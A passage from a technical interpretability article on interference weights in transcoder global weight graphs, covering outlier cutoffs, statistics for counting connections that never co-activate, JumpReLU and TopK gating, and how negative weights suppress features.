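$$\frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\text{Var}(r) + \text{Var}(n)}.$$

A correlation of 0.2 would mean that the real part accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the weights.

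Olah and colleagues credit Josh Batson with discovering the pattern in language models, during Anthropic's 2023 work on features in one-layer transformers. The researchers trained two transformers that differed only in their random seed and extracted features from each with a sparse autoencoder. They paired features that were active on the same text, then compared the features' *logit weights*, which are the fixed weights from a feature to each token the model could write next.

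A feature for Arabic script had a close match in the second transformer. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features had high weights to tokens used in Arabic script, while their weights to most other tokens showed little agreement. If the simple model holds, about three-quarters of the variation in the logit weights was accidental.

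Another feature responded to "pone", which appears in citations of the journal PLOS One, and predicted the full stop that comes next. Its activations had a correlation of 0.98 with those of its match in the other model, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Only the full stop had a high weight in both models. When the weights of a feature like this are ranked, the top one is real, but all the others may be accidental.

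In both cases the real weights stand out by size once we know what to look for. The weights of a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols, separate less cleanly. Tokens that rarely occur outside base64 had high weights, but many tokens that can also occur elsewhere had weights within the range of the accidental ones. For example, "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. Such a token may already be fairly likely for other reasons, so the best weight for it may be small. Some real weights are therefore small because a small weight is correct, and better training would not make them stand out.

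Comparing runs requires a second model and a way to match features between the two. The median feature in the first transformer had an activation correlation of only 0.72 with its closest match, so some weights may differ between runs because the matched features are not quite the same. The problem is greater in a global weight graph, where both the source and the target need a match. Training two transcoders on the same language model would not be enough to expose interference, because both would inherit that model's arrangement of features.

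Agreement between models is not conclusive either. Some overlap, such as that between words that share a topic, follows the statistics of the training text, so two models trained on the same text could both learn it. A weight that appears in both models is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could still have no useful effect.

### The case for trusting outliers

Golimblevskaia and colleagues do rely on the size of weights in WeightLens, a method that describes a transcoder's features from weights, without a dataset of activations. They assume that a connection is meaningful only if its weight is a statistical outlier, much larger than the others. Under this assumption, an outlier could still be meaningless.

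The researchers support the assumption partly with an example from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. A feature in layer 20 responds to forms of the word "all", and one feature in layer 16 and one in layer 18 have especially strong weights to it. Both connections also appeared when the researchers traced which features contributed to its activation on the prompt "The team completed all". The layer 18 feature made the second-largest contribution, 8.03. It also had a strong fixed weight from a feature in layer 0, and that connection appeared on the prompt too.

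For each earlier layer, WeightLens converts every weight from that layer to the target into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations it lies above the layer's average, and keeps those above 3. In a normal distribution, 0.135% of values are that high, so a layer of 16,384 features would produce about 22 outliers by chance. A target in layer 20 has 20 earlier layers, counting from layer 0, so it would have about 440 chance outliers in total. If the target also had 20 real inputs of the strength assumed in the table, about 17 of them would pass, and only 4% of the weights kept would come from real inputs.

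A higher cutoff makes the assumption more plausible for a transcoder of this size. At five standard deviations, the same target would have about 0.1 accidental outliers and three real ones. Anyone who needs only a few reliable connections, and doesn't mind missing the others, might reasonably start there. A cutoff of three is better suited to collecting candidates. WeightLens uses it this way, then checks the associated tokens by running them through the model.

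However, the normal distribution may understate how much interference there is among the largest weights. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B responds mainly to insects that live on plants, especially their larvae. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that one of its strongest connections is with a feature for questions and FAQ pages. They also ranked vocabulary tokens by the fixed weight from each token's embedding to the "all" feature in layer 20. The highest-ranking tokens included "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated the feature. Yet on the prompt about the team, the embedding of "all" made the largest contribution of any input, at 8.91.

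Outliers can be hard to judge even when they look sensible. A layer 3 feature that responds to Python code using the plotting library matplotlib has a strong weight from a layer 2 feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". The two features are plainly related, but when Golimblevskaia and colleagues gave the model those words on their own, the layer 3 feature stayed inactive. They concluded that they could not tell from the weights alone whether the connection matters only inside code or not at all.

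## Counting how many connections are never used

A weight's size doesn't show whether the model relies on it, so another approach is to run the model on text and count the connections whose two features never fire together. This gives a rough estimate of how much of a global weight graph is unused. The count needs a baseline, because most pairs of features in a large dictionary would never fire together even if every weight were meaningful.

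### The procedure

1. Choose the features. A sample is enough, provided that it comes with all of its input and output connections.
2. Choose a corpus and run the model and its transcoders on it.
3. On each token, list the active features and mark every pair that includes a sampled feature.
4. Compute the virtual weights of the sampled features' connections and sort them into bins by size, keeping positive and negative weights apart.
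5. For each bin, report the number of connections and the share whose features co-activated at least once.

Sampling reduces the memory needed for the third step. Marking every pair that includes one of 1,000 sampled features in a dictionary of 10 million takes one bit per pair, or about 1.25 gigabytes. The full graph, with its 47 trillion pairs, would need almost 6 terabytes. Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features, and a dictionary of 1 billion would have 10,000 times as many pairs as one of 10 million.

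Dead features need to be removed before counting because they never activate, so all their connections are unused by definition. If 30% of a dictionary's features are dead, 51% of its pairs contain at least one dead feature. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the share of dead features ranges from under 5% to over 95% across language, vision, protein and genomic models, although a dictionary with no dead features was possible for every language model in the study.

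Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the sample. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes an experiment on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that counts connections only for features that fire at least once in about 1 million tokens. A feature that fires on average once in every 10 million tokens would usually fail this test, but would fire about 15 times in 150 million tokens.

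### The count in 18L

Ameisen and colleagues started from features that were active on addition prompts and appeared in pruned attribution graphs, which keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the model's output. They sampled 1,000 of these features, spread evenly across the layers, and computed the virtual weights of all their input and output connections. They recorded which pairs co-activated on about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data, and compared the distribution of all the weights with the distribution for pairs that co-activated at least once.

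Most weights were small, and the smallest were mostly unused. In many of their bins, fewer than 10% of the connections had ever been used. Large negative weights were often unused too, perhaps because they keep the target feature off. But a significant proportion of the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile were also unused. A positive weight pushes its target towards firing, so it cannot explain why the two features never fire together.

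One weight in a million lies beyond this percentile. The CLTs for 18L ranged from 300,000 to 10 million features. In the largest, 1,000 features have about 9.4 billion connections, so about 9,400 weights would lie beyond the percentile. The same number of features in the smallest CLT would have about 280 such weights.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as suggestive of interference in 18L but not conclusive, because the sample may have missed crucial tokens on which these connections are used. It is also uncertain how well the result represents the whole graph. Choosing features because they are active on particular prompts favours features that fire often, and these have more chances to co-activate with others. A random sample might therefore contain more unused connections. (Turner, Wu and Batson later attributed this count to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model, but the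 original appendix reports it for 18L.)

### How many pairs chance would leave unused

In the largest dictionary, nearly all pairs must be unused. If exactly 88 features are active on every token, each token has 3,828 pairs of active features, about 3,600 of which connect features in different layers. Over 150 million tokens, that is about 540 billion co-activations. The graph has 47 trillion pairs, so even if no pair repeated, only about 1.2% could be used.

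We can also estimate the chance for a particular pair. If the source is active on a fraction $p_s$ of tokens, the target on a fraction $p_t$, and the two are independent, the expected number of co-activations in $n$ tokens is

$$\lambda_{st} = n \, p_s \, p_t,$$

and the probability of seeing none is about $e^{-\lambda_{st}}$. With 88 of 10 million features active, the average feature fires on 0.00088% of tokens, or 1,320 times in 150 million. Two such features would co-activate 0.012 times on average, which leaves a 98.8% chance that their connection is unused. "Unused" is the normal state of a pair in a dictionary of this size and says little about interference.

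However, real features differ greatly in how often they fire. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often features fired in three sparse autoencoders of different sizes. Over the middle of the range, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to rank, so the 1,000th most common feature fired about ten times as often as the 10,000th. The rarest features fired even less often than this pattern predicts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on synthetic data, uses a similar distribution by default because the frequencies of concepts in natural data follow power laws.

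The table shows how much this matters. It assumes 88 active features per token, 150 million tokens and independent features. In the last column, each feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, capped at one activation per token.

| Features in the dictionary | Expected co-activations of two average features | Unused pairs if all features are equally common | Unused pairs if frequency falls with rank |
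|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 12.9 | less than 0.001% | about 50% |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 31% | about 89% |
| 10 million | 0.012 | 98.8% | about 99.7% |

In the smallest dictionary, two features of average frequency would co-activate about 13 times, but about half of all pairs would still be unused because the typical feature is much rarer than the average. A few very common features account for most of the co-activations.

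The interpretation of the 18L result therefore depends on which dictionary Ameisen and colleagues used, and their description of the count does not specify this. If the dictionary had 10 million features, a large unused share among the biggest weights would be close to what you would expect by chance for any set of pairs, but the same share would be more surprising with 300,000 features, especially for common ones.

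The expected number of co-activations depends on the square of the fraction of features that are active, so the number of active features matters as much as the size of the dictionary. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, three times as many as the largest for 18L, but an average of 235 are active per token. Two average features would co-activate 0.009 times in 150 million tokens, close to the figure for 18L.

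The activation rule can also change the count of unused connections. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several transcoders trained with a budget of 360 active features per token. One of them applies thresholds after training, leaving only 289 active when the model runs. With dictionaries of equal size, 360 active features would produce 55% more chance co-activations than 289.

A better baseline uses the measured frequency of each feature. For each connection in a bin, the probability that the two features co-activate at least once by chance is $1 - e^{-\lambda_{st}}$. The average of these probabilities is the share of connections in the bin expected to be used by chance. A bin of large weights that contains many common features therefore gets a higher baseline than a bin of rare features.

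Comparing bins is also more informative than looking at one alone. Suppose that 5% of the connections with small weights are used, compared with 60% of those with the largest positive weights. If unrelated pairs are used 5% of the time in both bins, at least 58% of the largest weights must join related features. At most 42% would then be candidates for interference, even though almost all of the small weights are also unused. Ameisen and colleagues print the used share of each bin on their plot, so readers can make this comparison for 18L.

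### What zero sightings can rule out

Suppose that a pair co-activates on a fraction $q$ of tokens. The probability of seeing no co-activations in $n$ independent tokens is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero sightings:

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 150 million tokens, this 95% upper bound is one co-activation per 50 million tokens. Two independent, average features in the largest 18L dictionary would co-activate only once per 13 billion tokens. A pair could therefore co-activate about 260 times as often as chance predicts and still plausibly be absent from the sample.

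Showing that two average features co-activate less often than chance would take about 39 billion tokens, enough to expect three co-activations by chance. Ameisen and colleagues trained the largest 18L CLT on only about 3 billion tokens. Common features need far fewer. If two features each fire on one token in 1,000, we would expect 150 co-activations by chance in 150 million tokens, so seeing none is strong evidence that they co-activate less often than chance.

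Dividing by the number of times the source fired, instead of the total number of tokens, often gives a more useful bound. If the source fired 1,320 times and the target was never active with it, the target is probably active on less than 0.23% of the tokens where the source fires. If the source fired only 30 times, the bound is about 10%, and the connection could still be important for that source.

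Both bounds assume tokens are independent, but features tend to fire repeatedly within the same document. A feature for a rare chemical might fire 50 times in one article and nowhere else, which is effectively one observation rather than 50. Counting documents instead of tokens gives a more cautious bound.

The bound also applies to one pair at a time. Among a million pairs that each co-activate once per 50 million tokens on average, about 50,000 would not co-activate at all in a sample of 150 million tokens. A list of unused connections drawn from billions of pairs will therefore include many that would be used in a second sample.

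### Why so few weights are idle in the one-layer transformer

A count from 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores every virtual weight in the one-layer transformer by its *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Of the 331,350,016 weights, 315,487,613 had an effectiveness above zero, so less than 5% were completely idle.

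This model's weights can take effect far more often than the connections between features in 18L. The model has only one MLP layer, so none of its weights connects one feature to another. About 37% of the weights lead to an output token. Unlike a feature, an output token does not need to cross a threshold, and the model gives every token some probability, so these weights affect the prediction whenever their source is active.

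About 82% of the weights, including some that lead to outputs, either pass through an attention head or help determine where the head attends. Attention spreads over all earlier tokens. Most receive very little, but few receive exactly zero, so a source can have a small effect at many later positions.

The sources are also much more common. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so the average token appears about 131,000 times in the sample. The average feature in the largest 18L dictionary fires 1,320 times in 150 million tokens.

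Even the test for weights that lead to features counts more weights as used than a co-activation test would. It recomputes the feature's activation without the weight, so a negative weight that keeps the feature off can have an effect even if the source and the feature are never active together.

However, a weight can have an effectiveness above zero and still matter little. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of the weights and raise the model's loss, which was about 3.38, by only about 0.01. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 12.7% had no measured effect on the loss when removed. The idle share of the network is thus about 5% if "idle" means having no effect on the output probabilities, 13% if it means having no effect on the loss, and 70% if it means having so little effect that removing these weights barely raises the loss. None of these figures is comparable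 with the share of connections that never co-activate in 18L.

### Choices that change the count

Whether a connection counts as used can depend on the corpus. Suppose two features fire only in Python code, each independently on one token in 1,000. If Python makes up 1% of a corpus of 150 million tokens, we would expect 1.5 co-activations, with a 22% chance of none. In a corpus of the same size that contains only Python, we would expect 150. Golimblevskaia and colleagues similarly object that scores that multiply weights by co-activation statistics depend on the dataset as well as the weights.

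The corpus should therefore cover the uses of the model that the graph is meant to explain. Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT for 18L only on pretraining text because 18L had no further training. They trained the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku on finetuning data as well. Finetuning is the later stage that adapts a model to its intended uses, so a count for Haiku on pretraining text alone could miss connections that matter mainly in conversations with users.

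In a narrow domain, researchers can sometimes test every prompt instead of a sample. Ameisen and colleagues ran their models on all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 in one fixed format. If two features don't co-activate on any of these prompts, the connection between them is unused throughout that domain. It may still be used on other text, or even on the same sums in another format.

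Another choice is whether to count weak activations. Features often activate weakly on several unrelated things, which can make a connection look used when the features' main meanings never occur together. A single weak overlap in 150 million tokens is enough to move a pair from "unused" to "used". Raising the activation cutoff removes many of these overlaps. If the new cutoff discards half of each feature's activations and the features are independent, a quarter of the chance co-activations remain.

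A high cutoff can also exclude real connections, because a target may depend on many weak inputs. Reporting the count at two or three cutoffs shows how much it depends on the cutoff. Separating pairs that co-activated once or twice from pairs that did so hundreds of times also shows this.

Co-activation on the same token is the right criterion for the direct route. Counting influence through attention as well requires checking whether the source feature fires at the target's position or any earlier one. The one-layer transformer processes 1,024 tokens at once, and a text of that length has about 512 times as many such pairs of positions as single positions.

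This makes chance co-occurrences much more common. If 150 million tokens are divided into texts of that length, two independent, average features in the largest 18L dictionary would meet the wider criterion about six times, but would fire on the same token only 0.012 times. Nearly every pair of average features would then count as used, although most would have no meaningful interaction. A useful count for the attention route therefore also has to consider what the heads carry between the two positions.

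## What stops these connections from acting on real inputs

A virtual weight has an effect only through the activations of its two features. The source must be active to contribute anything, and the target must cross its threshold to pass anything on. For an unused connection, at least one of these conditions failed on every token in the sample. (Training tolerates such weights because they cost little or nothing as long as this holds.)

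### One connection on one token

On the direct route, the target $t$ receives an input of $a_s V_{st}$ from each source $s$ in an earlier layer. It also receives input from the token's embedding, from attention heads and from the errors that the transcoder makes in reproducing the MLPs. If $r_t$ is the total of this other input, a JumpReLU target fires when

$$b_t + r_t + \sum_s a_s V_{st} > \theta_t .$$

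Equivalently, the inputs must add up to more than the *effective threshold*, $\theta_t - b_t$. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues have no biases, so their effective threshold is $\theta_t$.

An inactive source feature contributes nothing, however large the weight. A source feature is inactive on nearly every token, so Turner and colleagues save computation by evaluating weights into features only where the source is active.

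When the source is on but the target stays off, the weight changes the target's pre-activation but not its output, which remains zero. Suppose the source has an activation of 3, the weight is 0.2, and the target has a threshold of 1, no bias, and no other active inputs. The source adds 0.6, which is too little to fire the target. It would need an activation above 5 to do so.

When both features are active, the target's activation equals its total input, including the source's contribution. If the source contributes 0.6 and other inputs contribute 0.5 in the same example, the target's activation is 1.1. The two features joined by an unused connection were never active together in the sample.

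| Other inputs | Total with the source | Target's activation | Activation without the source | Effect of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2 | 0.6 |

The last column uses the formula with which Turner and colleagues measure a weight's effect on a feature. If $u_t$ is the target's pre-activation, the effect is

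$$\text{JumpReLU}(u_t) - \text{JumpReLU}(u_t - a_s V_{st}).$$

With other inputs of 0.5, the source's effect is almost twice its attribution of 0.6, because the target would not have fired without the source.

Removing a positive weight can only lower the target's pre-activation, so a target that was off stays off. A positive connection therefore had no direct effect on its target in a sample where the two features never fired together. A negative connection may have had a large effect, because it can keep the target off. For example, if the weight is −0.2, the source activation is 3 and the other inputs add up to 1.5, the total is 0.9, which is below the target's threshold. Without the weight, the target would have an activation of 1.5.

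### Noise from many sources at once

A target usually receives input from more than one unrelated source. In a late layer of the largest 18L dictionary, it may receive a small accidental input from most of the 88 features active on an average token.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate the size of this noise for features with random directions. They add up the vectors of $k$ active features, each with a length of about 1, in a space of $d$ dimensions. They then take the inner product of the sum with the direction of every inactive feature. For a given length of the sum, these readings are independent and follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Their standard deviation is very close to

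$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

For 88 features in 4,096 dimensions, the total interference is about 0.15. Each feature typically contributes 1/64, or about 0.016, in either direction. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the total is about 9.4 times a single contribution rather than 88 times.

In the same model, an active feature's reading averages 1, with almost the same noise around it. The table shows what would happen on one token if all 10 million features, 88 of them active, had the same threshold.

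| Threshold | Inactive features that fire by mistake | Active features that fail to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,200 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 210 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 0.00005 | 44 |

No threshold avoids both false firings and missed features. At 0.5, false firings outnumber real ones by more than 35 to one. At 1.0, a false firing occurs about once in 20,000 tokens, but half of the active features are missed. A larger dictionary also needs a somewhat higher threshold, because its largest accidental reading is likely to be larger.

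Training can reduce the noise below this estimate by turning a feature's encoder vector away from the decoder vectors of features that are often active alongside it. The estimate is also too high for a target feature in a middle layer, which receives direct input only from features in earlier layers. If only 44 of the active features are in those layers, the noise falls to about 0.10.

On the other hand, the noise grows with the strength of the sources. For activations $a_s$ and decoder vectors of length 1, its standard deviation is

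$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_s a_s^2}.$$

If one of the 88 sources has an activation of 20 and the others have activations of 1, the standard deviation more than doubles, to 0.34. About 2% of inactive features would then pass a threshold of 0.7.

Small inputs can also add up if they tend to have the same sign. It takes 64 inputs of typical size, all positive, to reach a total of 1. With random signs, 88 sources almost never reach that total. But if their weights to one target average 0.0114, the expected total is 1. This average is smaller than a typical accidental weight, so no single connection would look unusual. A negative bias can cancel the total if the total is about the same on every token, but not if it appears only in certain contexts.

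### Lowering the bias or adding a threshold

With an ordinary ReLU, a bias negative enough to block accidental inputs also weakens real signals, as in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders to avoid this.

Its threshold separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. The next table compares the methods on three inputs.

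| Input to the feature | ReLU | ReLU with a bias of −1 | JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, all of it accidental | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5, a weak real signal | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4, a strong real signal | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Lengthening the decoder vector cannot fully repair the loss caused by the bias. Multiplying it by 4/3 would restore the strong signal to 4, but the weak signal would still have less than half its proper effect.

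The threshold is harder to train than a bias. A tiny change in the threshold leaves the output unchanged on almost every token, so its gradient is almost always zero and ordinary gradient descent can't adjust it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the effect of moving the threshold from pre-activations that fall in a narrow window around it. Their training loss adds a fixed penalty for each active feature, so the threshold settles where an activation just above it reduces the reconstruction error, on average, by the size of the penalty.

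This rule does not aim to block interference specifically. It does so because false firings usually make the reconstruction worse. A higher penalty would also block weak but real activations, and could thereby turn a useful connection into an unused one. (The CLTs for 18L have a different sparsity penalty, so their thresholds need not settle at exactly this point.)

JumpReLU's threshold may make false firings rarer, but each one is larger because JumpReLU outputs the full input, including the accidental part, once the total crosses the threshold. In the earlier example, the total input is 1.1, more than half of which comes from the unrelated source. JumpReLU gives an activation of 1.1, while a ReLU with a bias of −1 would give only 0.1.

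JumpReLU remains in use. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU autoencoders, along with transcoders, for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Competition instead of a fixed threshold

A TopK transcoder has no fixed threshold. On each token, it keeps the $k$ features with the largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses TopK because it sets the number of active features directly, without tuning a sparsity penalty.

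Whether a target fires then depends on the other features as well as its own input. *Cross-Layer TopK* extends the competition to the whole model. Each feature's score is its pre-activation, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by the combined length of its decoder vectors. In a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, the 360 highest-scoring features are active on each token, regardless of layer.

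Suppose accidental inputs give a target a pre-activation of 0.6 and its decoder vectors have a combined length of 2, so its score, the product of the two, is 1.2. The target stays off on a token where 360 other features score at least 1.5, but fires on one where the 360th-highest score among the others is 1.0. Tokens with few strong features are the most exposed to interference because the transcoder fills the rest of its 360-feature budget with weaker positive scores.

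One feature can keep another off by taking the last available place among the active features, which requires no weight between them. The feature that takes the place can even belong to a later layer. Two features in a global weight graph may therefore have a positive connection but never co-activate, with no negative weight to explain why.

Competition also varies by layer. The Qwen CLT has 32,768 features per layer, but on average only 14.4 are active in layer 16 and 0.9 in layer 36. This alone makes a target in layer 36 likely to have many unused inputs.

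A variant called BatchTopK chooses the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens during training. Since ordinary use has no such batch, each feature needs a fixed threshold afterwards. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes the usual method, which averages the feature's smallest surviving activation from each training batch where it fired. Features tend to fire in bursts, so this average comes mostly from batches in which the feature was unusually strong. The thresholds end up too high, especially for rare features, so only 289 features are active in use instead of 360, and the share of the MLP outputs' variance that the CLT fails to explain rises from 27.0% to 29.0%. An unused connection in such a transcoder may therefore result from a badly set threshold.

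Fixed thresholds and TopK also respond differently to noise. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes adding random noise to the pre-activations of autoencoders during training. With a target of 256 active features, the JumpReLU versions had 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, but overshot the target by 30% at another. In the TopK versions, noise could change which features were active but not how many. Interference may be less random than this added noise.

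Some transcoders also have an ungated path. The transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* add a linear function of their input directly to their output, so part of a source's signal can reach later layers even if it activates no transcoder feature.

### A newline feature with large position weights

An example from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that large inputs can also cancel one another before they reach the threshold. One feature in the one-layer transformer fires strongly only on newlines. Its 50 strongest activations all come from repeated blocks of declarations, such as lists of class members in Java or C#.

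The feature's largest positive weights come from the vectors that mark a token's position in the text, so someone reading those weights would conclude that the feature responds to position. The weight from the newline token itself is only weakly positive and ranks far down the list.

Position reaches the feature in two ways. The current position contributes directly, and attention heads bring in contributions from the current and earlier positions. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position in 271 texts, including the 31 where the feature fired most strongly and 120 chosen at random. The two inputs almost cancelled. A line fitted to them had a slope of −0.993 and accounted for 91% of the variance. At its largest, their sum was about 30% of the feature's effective threshold.

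The position weights are therefore large, and their sources are active on real text, but together they cannot make the feature fire. We also cannot interpret the direct set or the attention-carried set alone. Deleting only the direct position weights would leave the attention-carried input without its counterpart, which could make the feature fire in the wrong places.

Most of the signal that fires the feature comes through attention from earlier tokens in the code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but they have strong negative weights to the feature, so it needs more attention input to fire on them. For example, if the effective threshold is 10 and a whitespace token contributes −6, the other inputs must exceed 16. As a result, the feature stays off on most whitespace, although it fires weakly on some.

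The negative whitespace weights and the small newline weight were among the most effective direct inputs to the feature. A list of the feature's largest positive weights would have left them all out.

### Output tokens have no threshold

Connections to output tokens face a different obstacle. A source adds $a_s V_{sj}$ to the *logit* of token $j$, which is the token's score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities. A function called softmax then gives each token the probability

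$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing.

An accidental weight has little effect if the token's logit is far below those of its competitors. Adding 3 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 20. If the token's probability was 1 in 20 million, it rises to about 1 in a million, which hardly affects the other tokens. If it was 0.5%, it rises to 9%.

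The cost follows the same pattern. Turner and colleagues show that when $j$ is not the correct next token, removing the weight changes the loss by

$$\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-a_s V_{sj}})\big).$$

Here $p_j$ is the token's probability with the weight in place. For an input of 3, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.000001 if $p_j$ is 0.000001, and by about 0.09 if $p_j$ is 0.09. The same weight is therefore almost 100,000 times as harmful when its target is a plausible continuation.

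The one-layer model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE correctly despite its misleading connections because it adds up the scores from three paths. The direct path from the input to the output contributes most to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". None of them ranks the correct token, "E", first, but all three give it a fairly high score, so it has the highest total. The large weight from "IN" to "utions" matters little because other paths lower the score of "utions".

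Softmax never removes a weak signal completely, so it is useful to ask whether an output token is ever a serious candidate when the source feature fires.

### The original model has different gates

The thresholds discussed so far belong to the transcoder. The original MLP's neurons may respond to an input that leaves a transcoder feature at zero. Some of that response may then appear in the transcoder's reconstruction error, which the global weight graph does not record.

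*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that features that closely match a single neuron fire on only some of the tokens that activate the neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median feature of this kind fired about a third as often as its neuron. An input that doesn't activate such a feature could still change the neuron's output.

The problem is worse for features that don't match neurons. Transcoders and MLPs respond similarly to small changes in their input mainly on the features that do match neurons. Most of the others also changed from one training run to another. In transcoders with about 1 million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second run. Whether a particular input reaches an active feature may therefore depend on the random seed used to train the transcoder.

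Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the replacement model follows the original when the residual stream is disturbed. They added the transcoder's reconstruction errors back in and held the attention patterns fixed, so that the two models agreed exactly before the disturbance. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over further layers. Because a disturbance can activate inactive features, this partly tests the gates. The result suggests that the gates predict effects on the next layer reasonably well, but predict effects many layers later poorly.

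The original model probably has its own ways of suppressing interference. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a theoretical network in which error-correcting layers round values back to −1, 0 or 1. Rounding removes small errors but fails if interference has moved a value too far from the correct one. Unlike a transcoder, such a network does not need a separate unit for every feature.

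Some experimental evidence suggests that language models correct errors. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) disturbed the residual stream early in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the change near the end. Small disturbances had little effect, but as they grew, the effect eventually rose sharply.

They then compared disturbances along single candidate features with mixtures of two. One candidate was gender, which they obtained from the average difference between paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their model of the response depends on the sum

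$$\sum_i w_i \lvert f_i \cdot v \rvert^p,$$

where $v$ is the disturbance, $f_i$ is a feature direction and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it. If $p = 2$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as a single direction. If $p$ is larger, the model is less sensitive to the mixture, as we would expect if it preserves clear signals and suppresses interference spread over many features. The researchers found a $p$ of about 2.3 for directions based on paired sentences and about 2 for random directions.

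This distinction is much weaker than the one a transcoder's threshold makes. With $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two features needs to be only about 5% larger than a single feature to have the same effect. If the formula also held for 88 features, their even mixture would need to be about 34% larger. The flat response to small disturbances may do more to stop these connections, but it applies to random directions too. The experiments measured the combined effect of many layers, so they do not show whether the MLP that a particular transcoder imitates would block the same input.

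## When an unused connection still matters

Deleting every unused connection to clean up a global weight graph can remove connections that matter. Some may keep the target feature from firing. Others may act on text missing from the sample or on inputs designed to confuse the model. Unused connections can also produce misleading results when researchers force a feature to a high activation.

### Connections that keep a feature off

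Ameisen and colleagues describe an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a group of "can't answer" features leads the model to apologise and say that it doesn't know. Features for known entities, and for questions with known answers, suppress this group. The model answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Forcing the known-answer features on for the Batkin question makes the model name a sport, apparently at random.

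If a known-entity feature always switched off a "can't answer" feature, a filter based on co-activation would delete the weight between them. The remaining graph would show what turns the "can't answer" feature on but not what turns it off. Ameisen and colleagues consider this a potentially deep problem for global analysis.

The example only partly fits the description of an unused connection, because some "can't answer" features were weaker on the Jordan question rather than completely off. Some of the suppression may also travel through attention from the name to a later token, a route the basic virtual weight does not cover.

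### The counterfactual test

The formula that Turner and colleagues use to measure a weight's effect on a feature can also show whether a negative weight matters. If the target is off on a token where the source is active, but fires when its activation is recomputed without the source's contribution, the weight was keeping it off.

Suppose the target has a threshold of 2 and no bias, and its weight from the source is −1.5.

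| Token | Source's activation | Other inputs | Pre-activation | Pre-activation without the source | Target's activation without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | −5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The target is off on all three tokens. It would have fired on A and B without the source, so the weight suppresses it there, but it would have been off on C anyway. If the two features were unrelated and the model had packed them into opposite directions, we would expect almost every token to resemble C. The test can distinguish suppression from accidental overlap even when both produce the same large negative weight.

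Plain attribution does not capture this distinction. On token A, the source contributes −6 to the target's pre-activation. To estimate the effect on the target's output, a linear method multiplies this contribution by the slope of JumpReLU at the current pre-activation. The slope is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The target is below the threshold on this token, so the estimated effect is zero. The co-activation score that Ameisen and colleagues used for the "Say a game name" feature is also zero.

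These methods therefore miss suppression when it is complete. If the weight were −0.5 instead of −1.5, the source would contribute −2 on token A, and the target would still fire with an activation of 3. Linear attribution would record an effect of −2. With the weight at −1.5, the target is off and the recorded effect is zero, although the true effect is −5.

The test is practical for a short list of connections because it runs only on the tokens where the source feature is active. A researcher could start with a feature's most negative weights.

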